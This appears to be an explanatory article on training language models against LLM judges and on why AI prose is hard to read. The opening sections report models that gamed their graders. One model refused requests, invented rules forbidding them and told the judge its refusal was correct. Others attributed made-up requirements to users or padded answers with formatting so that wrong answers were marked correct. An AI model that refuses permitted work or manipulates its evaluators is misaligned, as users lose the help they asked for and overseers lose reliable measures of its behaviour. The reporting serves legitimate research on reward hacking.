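Liu and colleagues read the answers that were earning higher gold-standard scores and found that the Llama model trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. In all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected, the model declined the request, made up a rule that forbade it, and added text telling the grader that the refusal was correct. When one user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the gold-standard judge accepted the invented rule and recommended a score of 9 for the refusal.

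The judge was already instructed to give a very poor score to any answer designed to get a high one. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this strategy, but the gold-standard judge still failed to detect it.

The reasoning judges had probably picked up the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a trick that worked on them also worked on it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges in the table support this explanation. They agreed with the gold-standard judge almost equally well, but only the tricks learned against the judge that had imitated its reasoning also worked on the gold-standard judge.

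The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with a fixed competitor's. These are the win rates, adjusted for length and formatting:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
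| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

On the creative writing benchmark, a small model from 2024 scored almost as high as o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Its score came from the same refusals and self-praise. The two Qwen models trained in the same way scored much lower, so whether training produces such a strategy depends partly on the starting model.

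The version in the second row was trained with a judge that picked the better of two answers. Its answers attributed made-up requirements to the user and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark the competitor down for ignoring them. On the hard prompts, which are mostly technical, GPT-4.1 had to write its own answer before comparing the other two, but this didn't prevent the mistake. Without the adjustment for length and formatting, the trained model won over 97% of comparisons in both categories.

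The benchmark's judge, format and requests all differed from those used in training, and it still failed to reveal the problem. A high score from a second language model is therefore weak evidence that training against the first worked. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed these refusals immediately, but a quick reading could miss subtler ways a model had learned to please a judge.

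### Bonus jokes and extra headings

The post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* describes a milder case, an informal experiment that trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write jokes, using GPT-4.1's ratings as the reward. When the reward was a simple rating from 1 to 5, Qwen kept repeating well-known jokes. With a longer rubric that also rewarded originality, it wrote absurd stories and began adding "bonus jokes" at the end. GPT-4.1 gave one bonus joke, which featured a tiny alien spaceship, 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality, but the experimenters disagreed with these scores. By the covariance rule, even slightly higher scores for responses with bonus jokes make such jokes more common, whether or not human readers find them tiresome.

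They then asked GPT-4.1 to rate only how funny each joke was, taking originality into account. Scores rose steadily again, and one of the two top-rated jokes was about a timeshare in hell. They were worried by GPT-4.1's high ratings for jokes about people being scammed by the devil, so they restarted from an earlier point in training, but they found the eventual top-rated joke no funnier.

The wording of the judge's instructions makes a large difference. One commenter asked Claude to rate a joke from the experiment, and it gave 6 out of 10 but couldn't explain it. When the commenter warned that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, Claude gave 3 out of 10 and criticised the joke accurately. Another commenter tried something similar and still got 7. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes a loose repetition of the experiment that multiplied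 a humour score by a relevance score and produced quite different jokes. A hobby project, *jokegen2-1t-rl*, had to forbid laughter cues because the model would otherwise learn to add them to everything.

In another case, a model learned to get its factual answers marked correct by changing their layout. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions, with GPT-4o checking each answer against the correct one. After about 400 steps, the share of answers GPT-4o marked correct on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. In a later check on 150 questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The model had begun to add headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of supposed context.

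Su tested whether the layout was responsible by having GPT-4o reformat other models' answers without changing their content. In nearly every case, the judge then marked 7 to 13 percentage points more of the answers correct. Repeating the grading would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4o gave at least 95% of the answers the same grade all five times.

Only one of 16 training runs went wrong in this way. Su later replaced the long grading instructions with five lines telling the judge to check only whether two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This method needs a known answer to compare against, so it doesn't help with reports or explanations, which have no single correct text.

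### Ranking an agent's attempts

Developers can also use a judge to reward agents. OpenPipe's tool *RULER* gives a judge the full records of several attempts, usually four to eight, at one task. The judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for how well it achieved the goal, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. Developers don't have to write a reward for the task, but they can add criteria, such as conciseness and clarity in the responses.

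OpenPipe argues that a judge can compare attempts more easily than it can score each one alone, and that GRPO needs only relative scores. It reports that on three of four tasks, models trained on a judge's relative scores did slightly better than models trained with hand-written rewards. OpenPipe sells training tools and chose the tasks.

Comparing attempts at the same task does correct for a judge that is stricter on some tasks than on others, because subtracting the group mean removes the difference. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences, as it did with the length penalty. If the judge gives the attempts nearly equal scores, a slight bias toward bullet points can decide their order and still produce as large an update as a wide gap in scores would.

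Comparing responses within a group also doesn't remove a bias that favors some of them over others. In the documentation's example, which uses jokes about computers, the judge gives 0.9 to a joke with a second joke attached and 0.5 to a one-line joke. One example proves little, but training on this preference would make the model add second jokes more often.

### Do judges prefer long answers?

Recent studies differ on how strongly judges favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model had written it. By contrast, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges.

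Longer medical answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the grading criteria, so the first result doesn't prove a bias. A better test is to add text without improving the content. When *Judging the Judges* compared padded answers with shorter ones, three of the five judges preferred the padded answers, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut off. Developers therefore have to test the judge they plan to use, preferably on the kind of text it will grade.

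Even a modest preference for longer answers can have a large effect over a long training run. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a reward that estimates which answers people prefer, and the average answer on one benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that took length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the extra text wasn't necessary for a high score. The effect on length also depends on the type of request. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a reward model lengthened answers from 668 to 729 tokens when training used chat requests, but shortened them to 400 when it used mathematics problems.

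Training on such a reward can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash on a reward model's scores alone. GLM-4.7-Flash's creative-writing score, judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 47.5 to 80.6, but its score on IFBench fell from 53.0 to 40.1. IFBench uses programs to check whether answers follow precise instructions.

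### Why a correction for length can backfire

The obvious remedy is to reward shorter answers, but a small bonus can reverse the lesson that the model draws from quality. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, and the last one is short enough to earn a bonus of 0.06:

| Answer | Quality | Compared with the mean (0.77) | With the bonus | Compared with the new mean (0.785) |
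|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Above | 0.80 | Above |
| B | 0.78 | Above | 0.78 | **Below** |
| C | 0.76 | Below | 0.76 | Below |
| D (short) | 0.74 | Below | 0.80 | **Above** |

Training now reinforces D, the worst answer, and discourages B, whose own score hasn't changed. Weng and colleagues applied an existing length-control method to stored groups of answers. The method reversed 11.7% of the advantages when rewards were fine-grained and 0.3% when they converted the rewards to pass or fail.

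The paper's own method first computes the advantages from quality alone, then gives a bonus only to short answers that are already above average. Two models trained this way wrote about 30% fewer tokens and kept nearly all of the improvement from training. Two other methods kept about 70 to 75% of it at a similar length. The quality figures rely mainly on GPT-4.1's judgments, and the token counts include the models' hidden reasoning, so these results don't show whether people find the shorter answers easier to read.

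Penalizing length can also change behavior that nobody was measuring. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token, a small Llama model wrote shorter answers as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice results didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The model may have expressed more confidence because words such as "probably" take up tokens, so leaving them out slightly reduces the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also looked at 30 published methods for correcting biases in rewards and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect.

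### Do judges prefer their own writing?

In the medical study, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favored their own answers, although they didn't know who had written what. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria made no real difference, and revealing who had written each answer reduced the effect slightly. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing these rankings with doctors' opinions, so a model may sometimes detect real merits in its own answer that the others miss.

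Other experiments suggest that much apparent self-preference occurs when a judge can't solve a problem and chooses its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and counted how often the judge chose the replacement. This uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier experiments had measured.

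Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from what the judges rated. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then rated all the selections. Judges showed no preference for their own selections once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose ratings fell mostly on two adjacent scores. However, telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a 7-point scale, compared with telling it that another model had made it. The labels had this effect even when they were false.

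If judges favour their own text but not their own choice of ingredients, style is a likely cause. In GRPO, one model writes all the attempts in a group, so a bonus for the author would raise every score equally and cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. A preference for style would still affect training, because some attempts resemble the judge's own writing more than others. Training could then make the model write more like the judge, whether or not people like that style. In Epoch AI's office tasks, described earlier, models preferred their own output to better human work.

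### What the judge knows and the reader doesn't

A judge without any of these biases could still be a poor guide to whether people understand a text. It has the whole text available while it grades, so it can use a definition from thirty pages earlier as easily as one from the previous sentence. A person may have forgotten that definition, or missed it by starting in the middle. The judge has also learned the vocabulary of most technical fields, and it doesn't get tired or skip paragraphs.

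With agents, the judge also often has more information than the reader. Suppose an agent ends a long task with the message "p3 green after shim, seed issue in q-tests only". A judge that is given the full record, as RULER's is, can look up where the agent introduced "p3" and what the "shim" was. The engineer who receives the message may have seen none of that. If the judge gives this message the same score as a version in full sentences, the reward doesn't favour clarity, and a small length penalty is enough to make the shorthand more common.

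A developer can easily fix part of this problem by showing the judge only what the reader will see and having it answer questions about the message instead of rating its clarity. But a capable model may still guess correctly where a person would be confused. Making a strong model read as though it knew less is harder, so another approach is to use a weaker model as the judge.

### Training against a weaker checker

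OpenAI tried training a model against a language-model judge in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained a model on school mathematics with a reward only for the right answer. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, were slower and made more mistakes with solutions the model wrote after this training than with those it wrote before. This is experimental evidence that, at least in mathematics, rewarding only correctness can make explanations harder for people to check.

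They then trained the model, called the prover, to convince a much smaller model, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both.
2. The prover trained with RL in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for convincing solutions that were wrong.

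The next round began with training a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the judges' training ended before the writing model began to exploit them, so it included no examples of that exploitation.

The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new provers, some of which were rewarded only for convincing the verifier. These provers could exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded after the first round within 8,000 training steps.

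By the end of training, the contractors were as good at checking the helpful prover's solutions as they had been before training, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Contractors also found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws.

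Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. The hard-to-follow solutions also fit the argument about readers, because a strong verifier can follow a solution without every step spelled out.

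The method requires knowing which solutions are correct, and most writing has no answer key. Hidden tests might provide one for a coding agent's explanation, since a small model could read the explanation and predict which tests the code passes. But the contractors only had to find errors in short solutions, and success at that is easier to measure than whether someone has understood a long report well enough to act on it.

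*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed during training. The other learns to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. Accuracy did not fall, and the translated solutions looked more legible. The researchers left tests with human readers for later work, so there is less evidence that people can check these translations than for the original method.

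## Why AI prose has become harder to read

Many people think text from AI models has recently become harder to understand. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined the sentences themselves and found that the leading models make heavy use of several constructions that slow readers down. They suspect that training for correct and compact answers causes this, and they showed that a penalty on length can teach a small model to leave out optional words. But they didn't test whether readers understood the text less well, and a length penalty explains only some of the habits they found.

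### Six habits that slow readers down

Clark and colleagues are linguists and cognitive scientists at New York University and the University of Texas at Austin. They chose constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading.

People read a word faster when they can predict it, so unusual combinations of words slow them down. Clark and colleagues count pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large sample of human text. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so this probably means that each new test fails on the old code, as it should. Perplexity is a related measure of how badly a simple statistical model predicts each word from the two before it.

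Long dependencies strain the reader's memory. A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb, and the reader has to keep the first word in mind until reaching the second. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." Eight words separate "guitar" from its verb, "teaches". Long sentences have room for longer links, so Clark and colleagues average link length within five bands of sentence length and give each band the same weight for every writer. They leave out sentences longer than 30 words.

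In an object relative clause, the noun being described is the object of the clause's verb, as in "the house that the contractors built". The reader sees both "house" and "contractors" before the verb shows how they are related. Writers can leave out "that", which saves a word but removes the signal that a clause is starting.

English lets writers use nouns to describe other nouns, and Clark and colleagues count stacks of three or more nouns. Sonnet 5 wrote to a user, "You've basically installed a horror movie soundtrack generator in your skull". The reader has to work out which nouns belong together. An old newspaper headline, "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", can be misread as saying that the squad helped a dog bite someone.

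Models also turn nouns into verbs, as Claude Fable 5 did when it advised a user to "calendar it". The reader may first read "calendar" as a noun and then have to reinterpret it as a verb.

The remaining habit is giving a lifeless subject a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." Readers use whether something is alive to work out who is doing what, so a mismatch can make them interpret the sentence again.

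Most of these habits can also save words, which is why Clark and colleagues expected to find them. For example, "bottle the whiskey" is shorter than "put the whiskey in a bottle", and a programmer can write that a fault "bites" instead of "causes a problem".

However, some of the sentences they counted are easy to read. Their published examples include an essay in which a process "mirrors real-world challenges" and a chat reply about "the job you hate". Clark and colleagues acknowledge that common kinds of object relative clauses are less difficult. A high count therefore suggests that a text takes more effort to read on average, but it doesn't show where, or whether, readers got stuck.

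### What the models wrote

Nine of the 14 models are at or near the frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are small open models, which Clark and colleagues included to compare stages of training. Two are the base and instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruct model is also trained to answer requests. The other three are the base, instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo Think writes out its reasoning before it replies.

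Clark and colleagues collected three kinds of writing:

| Setting | Models | Sample | Human writing for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 120 conversations on ten everyday topics | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 9 | 45 sessions on five GitHub projects | StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites |
| Essays | 14 | 980 essays on seven school assignments | 2,934 high-scoring essays by US students |

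Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user in both the chats and the coding sessions. In the coding sessions, it acted as a project owner who knew what the software was for but not how every part worked. It first asked the agent to look for bugs, then asked about the fixes. Clark and colleagues analysed only the final message of each turn, with code blocks removed, so their sample is close to what a developer would read after an agent finishes a job.

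To separate a model's wording from its content, they also used a translation program to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the words but keeps roughly the same meaning. If a habit is rarer after this round trip, the model could have expressed the content another way.

Round-trip translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so it would probably remove rare word pairs from a good novelist's prose too. It doesn't lower rare pairs and perplexity in every text, since text from the small models (the two Llama models and Olmo's base model) showed little or no change in either. But those models may have written plainly in the first place. Running lively human prose through the same round trip would better show how much of the effect comes from translation itself.

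### What they found

Nearly all the frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word pairs than translations of their own text did, in all three settings. The same was mostly true of nouns used as verbs, lifeless subjects with animate verbs, and object relative clauses without "that". The models used fewer object relative clauses with "that" than the translations did, which fits a preference for dropping optional words, although the translation program could have contributed if it tends to add "that".

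Long dependencies and stacked nouns also became rarer after translation in chat and coding. In the essays, however, dependencies stayed the same or grew slightly longer, and the number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Clark and colleagues suggest that dense writing may develop over a long exchange, whereas each essay answers a single prompt. The subject could also explain the difference, since a report on a bug fix needs more technical terms than an essay about mobile phones at school.

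All nine of the larger models used rare word pairs more often than human writers did, and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally describe living things. In conversation, most of them also left longer gaps between grammatically linked words, stacked more nouns together, and used more object relative clauses without "that".

Within the Olmo family, the difference between a model's text and its translation was larger for the instruct model than for the base model, and larger still for Olmo Think, where it was as large as for the frontier models. All three Olmo models have 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the increase. Something in the later training probably explains it, but we can't tell what from this comparison, because the later models differ in both the examples they imitated and their rewards, and only Olmo Think reasons before it replies.

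Clark and colleagues' prompts also differed between the Olmo models in two ways. The base model can't chat, so it received each assignment as a document to continue, which may have led it to imitate a student. A technical fault replaced Olmo Think's instructions with a default prompt, so in the chats it was never asked to treat the exchange as a casual conversation. The fault matters less in the essays, where the missing instruction only gave the assistant's name and maker. The comparison of all three models relies on the essays because the base model wrote nothing else.

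Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on measures linked to difficulty. The 95% intervals did not overlap in eight of them. The comparisons aren't independent, because one awkward sentence can count under several measures, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the results were consistent across settings.

This result also complicates the idea that AI prose keeps getting harder to read. Clark and colleagues compared recent large models with smaller ones rather than following models over time. Their only comparison between successive versions of one model shows an improvement.

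### Are people really the easier writers?

The claim that models write less simply than people rests on less evidence than the table of samples suggests. Clark and colleagues measured rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects in human writing only for the essays. They used the human chat and coding text to decide which word pairs are rare, so they couldn't also fairly compare it with the models' writing on that measure, and they didn't count the other two habits in it.

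The two habits that all nine models share are therefore differences from the writing of students in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. Adult professionals may also use more metaphors and rarer combinations of words than these students, so a comparison with newspaper columnists could have come out differently.

The other human samples were written for different purposes than the models' text. Film dialogue, for example, uses short lines and seldom gives practical advice such as how to save for a house. Opus 5 listed "brokerage money market funds" among a user's options, but that stack of nouns is the ordinary name of a financial product. Round-trip translation helps account for such terms, because a translator has to keep them or find substitutes. The evidence that models choose unusual wording is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so more than people writing for the same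 purpose.

No reader took part in either experiment. Longer reading times are a sign of effort, but a reader may spend a little longer on an unusual phrase and still understand it perfectly. The measures also don't detect some of the worst obstacles, such as undefined abbreviations.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effort of reading. The researchers trained a program to predict how long people look at each word, using eye-tracking records from people reading newspaper articles, encyclopedia entries and an Agatha Christie novel. They then asked a language model to rewrite 496 human-written articles without changing the information. The program predicted that the rewrites would take slightly less time to read in total, because they were shorter, but more time per word. The rewrites used longer and less common words.

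An engineer with a long report to read might accept that exchange, since the financial cost depends on the total time. But the prediction covers only the time spent looking at the words, and a reader who has to go back to check what a sentence meant may lose more time than the shorter text saved. The program also processes one paragraph at a time, so it can't account for terms left unexplained in earlier paragraphs.

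Cekini and colleagues also found that the words in the rewrites were more predictable in context than those in the human articles. This may not conflict with the finding about rare word pairs. The two measures consider different amounts of text, so a pair of words can be new to a reference collection and still be easy to predict from the whole paper. The two studies also used different models and kinds of text.

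### Training a small model to be brief

Clark and colleagues could not observe how companies train their models, so they tested their explanation on a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model received a structured description of an event and had to turn it into one English sentence. For example, the description might list "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the event, "a book" as the thing sent and "the kids" as the recipients. Both of these answers are correct:

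- He mailed the kids a book.
- He mailed a book to the kids.

The second is one token longer. Other events allowed a choice between "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", or between "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". As a control, some events allowed two versions of equal length, such as "picked up the book" and "picked the book up".

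A program checked that each sentence contained all the phrases in their proper grammatical roles. The reward was:

```
reward = correct · well-formed − λ · (number of tokens)
```

The first two terms are 1 or 0, and λ is the length penalty per token. Clark and colleagues used four values of λ (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), with and without a KL penalty. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for 24 runs in total. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 attempts at each of eight events per step.

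They trained with the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to avoid magnifying small differences in length. The earlier formula for the effect of a length penalty therefore applies here without rescaling. If two correct sentences differ by Δ tokens, training with a KL coefficient β should eventually multiply the odds of the shorter one by exp(λ·Δ/β). Clark and colleagues set β to 0.04. For a difference of one token, and a model that starts with no preference, the formula gives:

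| Length penalty λ | Odds of the shorter sentence multiplied by | Share of shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 92% |

The real model did not start with an even preference, and 500 steps may not be enough to reach these values. But its preference for shorter sentences followed the same pattern, rising gradually as the length penalty grew.

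Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty led the model to choose the shorter form almost every time. For the two constructions with an optional "that", it did so over 98% of the time at every penalty above zero. People, by contrast, include "that" more often when the words after it are hard to predict, which helps the listener a little.

In the runs with neither penalty, the final share of short sentences fell anywhere between 0% and 100% depending on the random seed, an example of the chance drift described earlier. So one commercial model's strong preference for short forms isn't good evidence that its developer penalised length. The same preference in models from several companies is better evidence, if the companies trained them independently.

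### How far the habit spread

A length penalty would matter more to readers if it taught a model to compress everything it writes. Clark and colleagues therefore tested the trained models on six constructions that had not appeared in training. Two of them also have an optional "that", as in "was sure (that) the door was locked", and the preference for omitting it carried over to both.

It mostly did not carry over to the other four:

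| Shorter form | Longer form | Tokens saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | 1 | Shifted, but only without the KL penalty |
| all the cookies | all of the cookies | 1 | Already strongly preferred before training |
| to catch the train | in order to catch the train | 2 | No shift |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | usually 2 | No shift |

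The two constructions that would have saved the most tokens did not change. The model apparently learned particular ways to shorten sentences, especially leaving out "that", rather than a general preference for brevity. A larger model trained on many kinds of task might learn something more general, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

The experiment also didn't test most of the habits that Clark and colleagues found in the leading models. Nothing in the training tasks encouraged the model to invent verbs, stack nouns or use metaphors such as a conversation "eating its tail". Leaving out "that" is also one of the milder faults, since people often do it.

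The task also gave the model an unusually strong incentive to compress its grammar. Every phrase in the description had to appear word for word, so the model could save tokens only by choosing a shorter construction. A coding agent has many other ways to save tokens, such as reasoning more briefly, running fewer commands or leaving a section out of its report, and any of these saves far more than dropping a "that". However, a developer who keeps GRPO's usual division could get a strong effect from a much smaller penalty than those tested here.

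The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It doesn't establish whether such a penalty shaped Claude or GPT, and the models' behaviour gives some reason to doubt it. Clark and colleagues ended a coding session early if the agent's messages to the user reached about 8,000 tokens in total. Only Opus 5 reached that limit, in three of its five sessions. It wrote many sentences as well as dense ones, which would be unexpected if pressure to save tokens on replies were the main cause of the dense style.

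### Other explanations

Rewarding correct answers may be enough to make prose harder to follow, even if nobody penalises length. In OpenAI's experiment with provers and verifiers, a model rewarded only for correct answers wrote solutions that were longer and harder for people to check. This is consistent with Clark and colleagues' broader argument that rewarding correct answers takes people out of the process, so the model can score well without making itself understood. On this view, prose might become shorter when clarity isn't rewarded, but it could also change in other ways.

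Clark and colleagues cite earlier research that found training on human preferences rewards longer answers. They conclude that any pressure toward compression more plausibly comes from training on checkable tasks. This is reasonable for length, but a long answer can still consist of difficult sentences, so preference training could be responsible for some of the other habits. Earlier work that they cite links preference training to the overuse of particular words.

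A preference for striking language could explain the metaphors better than compression does. "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" is no shorter than "the whole conversation is going in circles". If human raters or model judges gave vivid phrases slightly higher scores, training would make those phrases more common, as happened with the bonus jokes described earlier. A judge who reads one answer may like a vivid phrase, but a user who reads hundreds of answers gets tired of such phrases.

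The AI researcher Peter Henderson has suggested another possible cause, which is that the style of a model's private reasoning enters its replies. Reasoning models write long passages before they answer, and the reward usually depends on the result, not on whether people can follow those passages. The model can therefore use clipped notes and invented labels in its reasoning without losing reward. The same weights produce the reply, so these habits may carry over.

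This suggestion would explain the rise from Olmo's instruct model to Olmo Think. It would also explain the difference between coding sessions and essays, if agents reason more during coding. But Clark and colleagues' explanation fits both results equally well. A developer could test the two explanations by applying the length penalty only to the private reasoning in one training run and only to the replies in another. If the replies became denser in the first run, the style would have to be spreading from the reasoning.

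Models may also learn the style from each other. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models can recognise the author of a text, and found that they sometimes attributed the writing of new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI. This is consistent with reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. If GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 picked up its style this way, the nine larger models in Clark and colleagues' study are not independent cases. A habit that began in one company's training could then appear in models whose developers never rewarded it.

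These explanations can all be true. A length penalty is a plausible cause of the missing "that", while a judge's taste is a more likely cause of the metaphors. The difference matters to developers because removing a length penalty would not fix a fault that came from the judge.

### Rewarding evenly spread information

If people find unpredictable words hard to process, a developer could try to reward text that spreads its difficulty evenly. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this idea, which comes from a psycholinguistic theory that speakers avoid packing too much information into one place. The information in a word is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. An optional "that" can spread information more evenly by adding an easy word just before a hard one.

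At first, Li and Xu rewarded evenness over the whole text. This worked badly, and it also isn't how people write, since an easy greeting may come before a difficult explanation. Their final version allows large differences across a text but discourages sudden jumps from one token to the next. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is:

```
score = 0.25 · spread − 0.75 · jumpiness

spread    = standard deviation of surprisal over the whole answer
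jumpiness = average of |s_1 − 2·s_2 + s_3| over every three neighbouring tokens
```

Suppose four tokens have surprisals of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their spread is 2.24, and their jumpiness is zero because surprisal rises steadily, so the score is 0.25 × 2.24 = 0.56. In the order 1, 7, 3, 5, the same values have the same spread but a jumpiness of 8, and the score falls to −5.44.

The method uses about 60,000 pairs of answers. A reward model had marked one answer in each pair as better, and training adjusts the model's probabilities until that answer has the higher score. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method did about as well as SimPO, an established method that uses the same pairs without a measure of evenness. Each method won about half of the comparisons, and language models judged all the results.

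The earlier version, which rewarded even surprisal everywhere, lowered Llama's win rate on one benchmark from 45.8% to 21.0%, while the final version raised it to 63.2%. For Mistral-7B, a reward based only on evenness over the whole text raised the average answer length from 1,500 to 7,221 tokens. Li and Xu think the model learned to exploit this reward, because long stretches of nonsense also make surprisal more even.

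They then tested whether training improved the use of "that" in about 4,800 sentences from recorded telephone conversations. They call "that" necessary if it would smooth out the surprisal and redundant if it would not, and they check whether the model prefers to include it or leave it out accordingly:

| | Before training | SimPO | Li and Xu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That" necessary, and the model prefers it | 495 of 681 (73%) | 617 of 798 (77%) | 676 of 867 (78%) |
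| "That" redundant, and the model leaves it out | 348 of 4,067 (9%) | 343 of 3,950 (9%) | 345 of 3,881 (9%) |

Li and Xu report 21% more correct choices than before training. That figure overstates the improvement, because they use each model's own probabilities to decide when "that" is necessary, and training increased the number of such cases. As a share of those cases, correct choices were hardly more common than with SimPO. All three models kept "that" in about nine out of ten sentences where it was redundant.

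A more general weakness of the method is that it measures surprisal with the model being trained, so the model's own shorthand may score as predictable even when it baffles readers. A separate model trained only on human text would be less likely to assign such shorthand low surprisal. Li and Xu did not test their method with readers, so the evidence that it makes text easier to understand is still indirect.

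### What developers report

According to Oberoi (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, Anthropic said that communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5 and that Opus 5.5 is better at it. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says that both of its new models write more clearly than the previous generation. Developers can also try to change the style with instructions, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes writing style among its topics.

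Anthropic has an interest in describing its new models favourably, but Clark and colleagues' measurements agree with it about Opus 5.5. So does a study by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 topics. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports these results:

| | Difference from human word use | "Mannered prose" score |
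|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0 | 6.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | 7.91 |

Anthropic uses "mannered prose" to mean writing that uses metaphor or flourish in place of direct expression. Claude Opus 5 assigned these scores, so they carry the usual risks of a model judge. GPT-6 Astra is furthest from human writers in word choice but closest to them in plainness, so rewarding similarity to human word use would not necessarily produce plainer prose. Graphite doesn't treat either measure as a test of quality.

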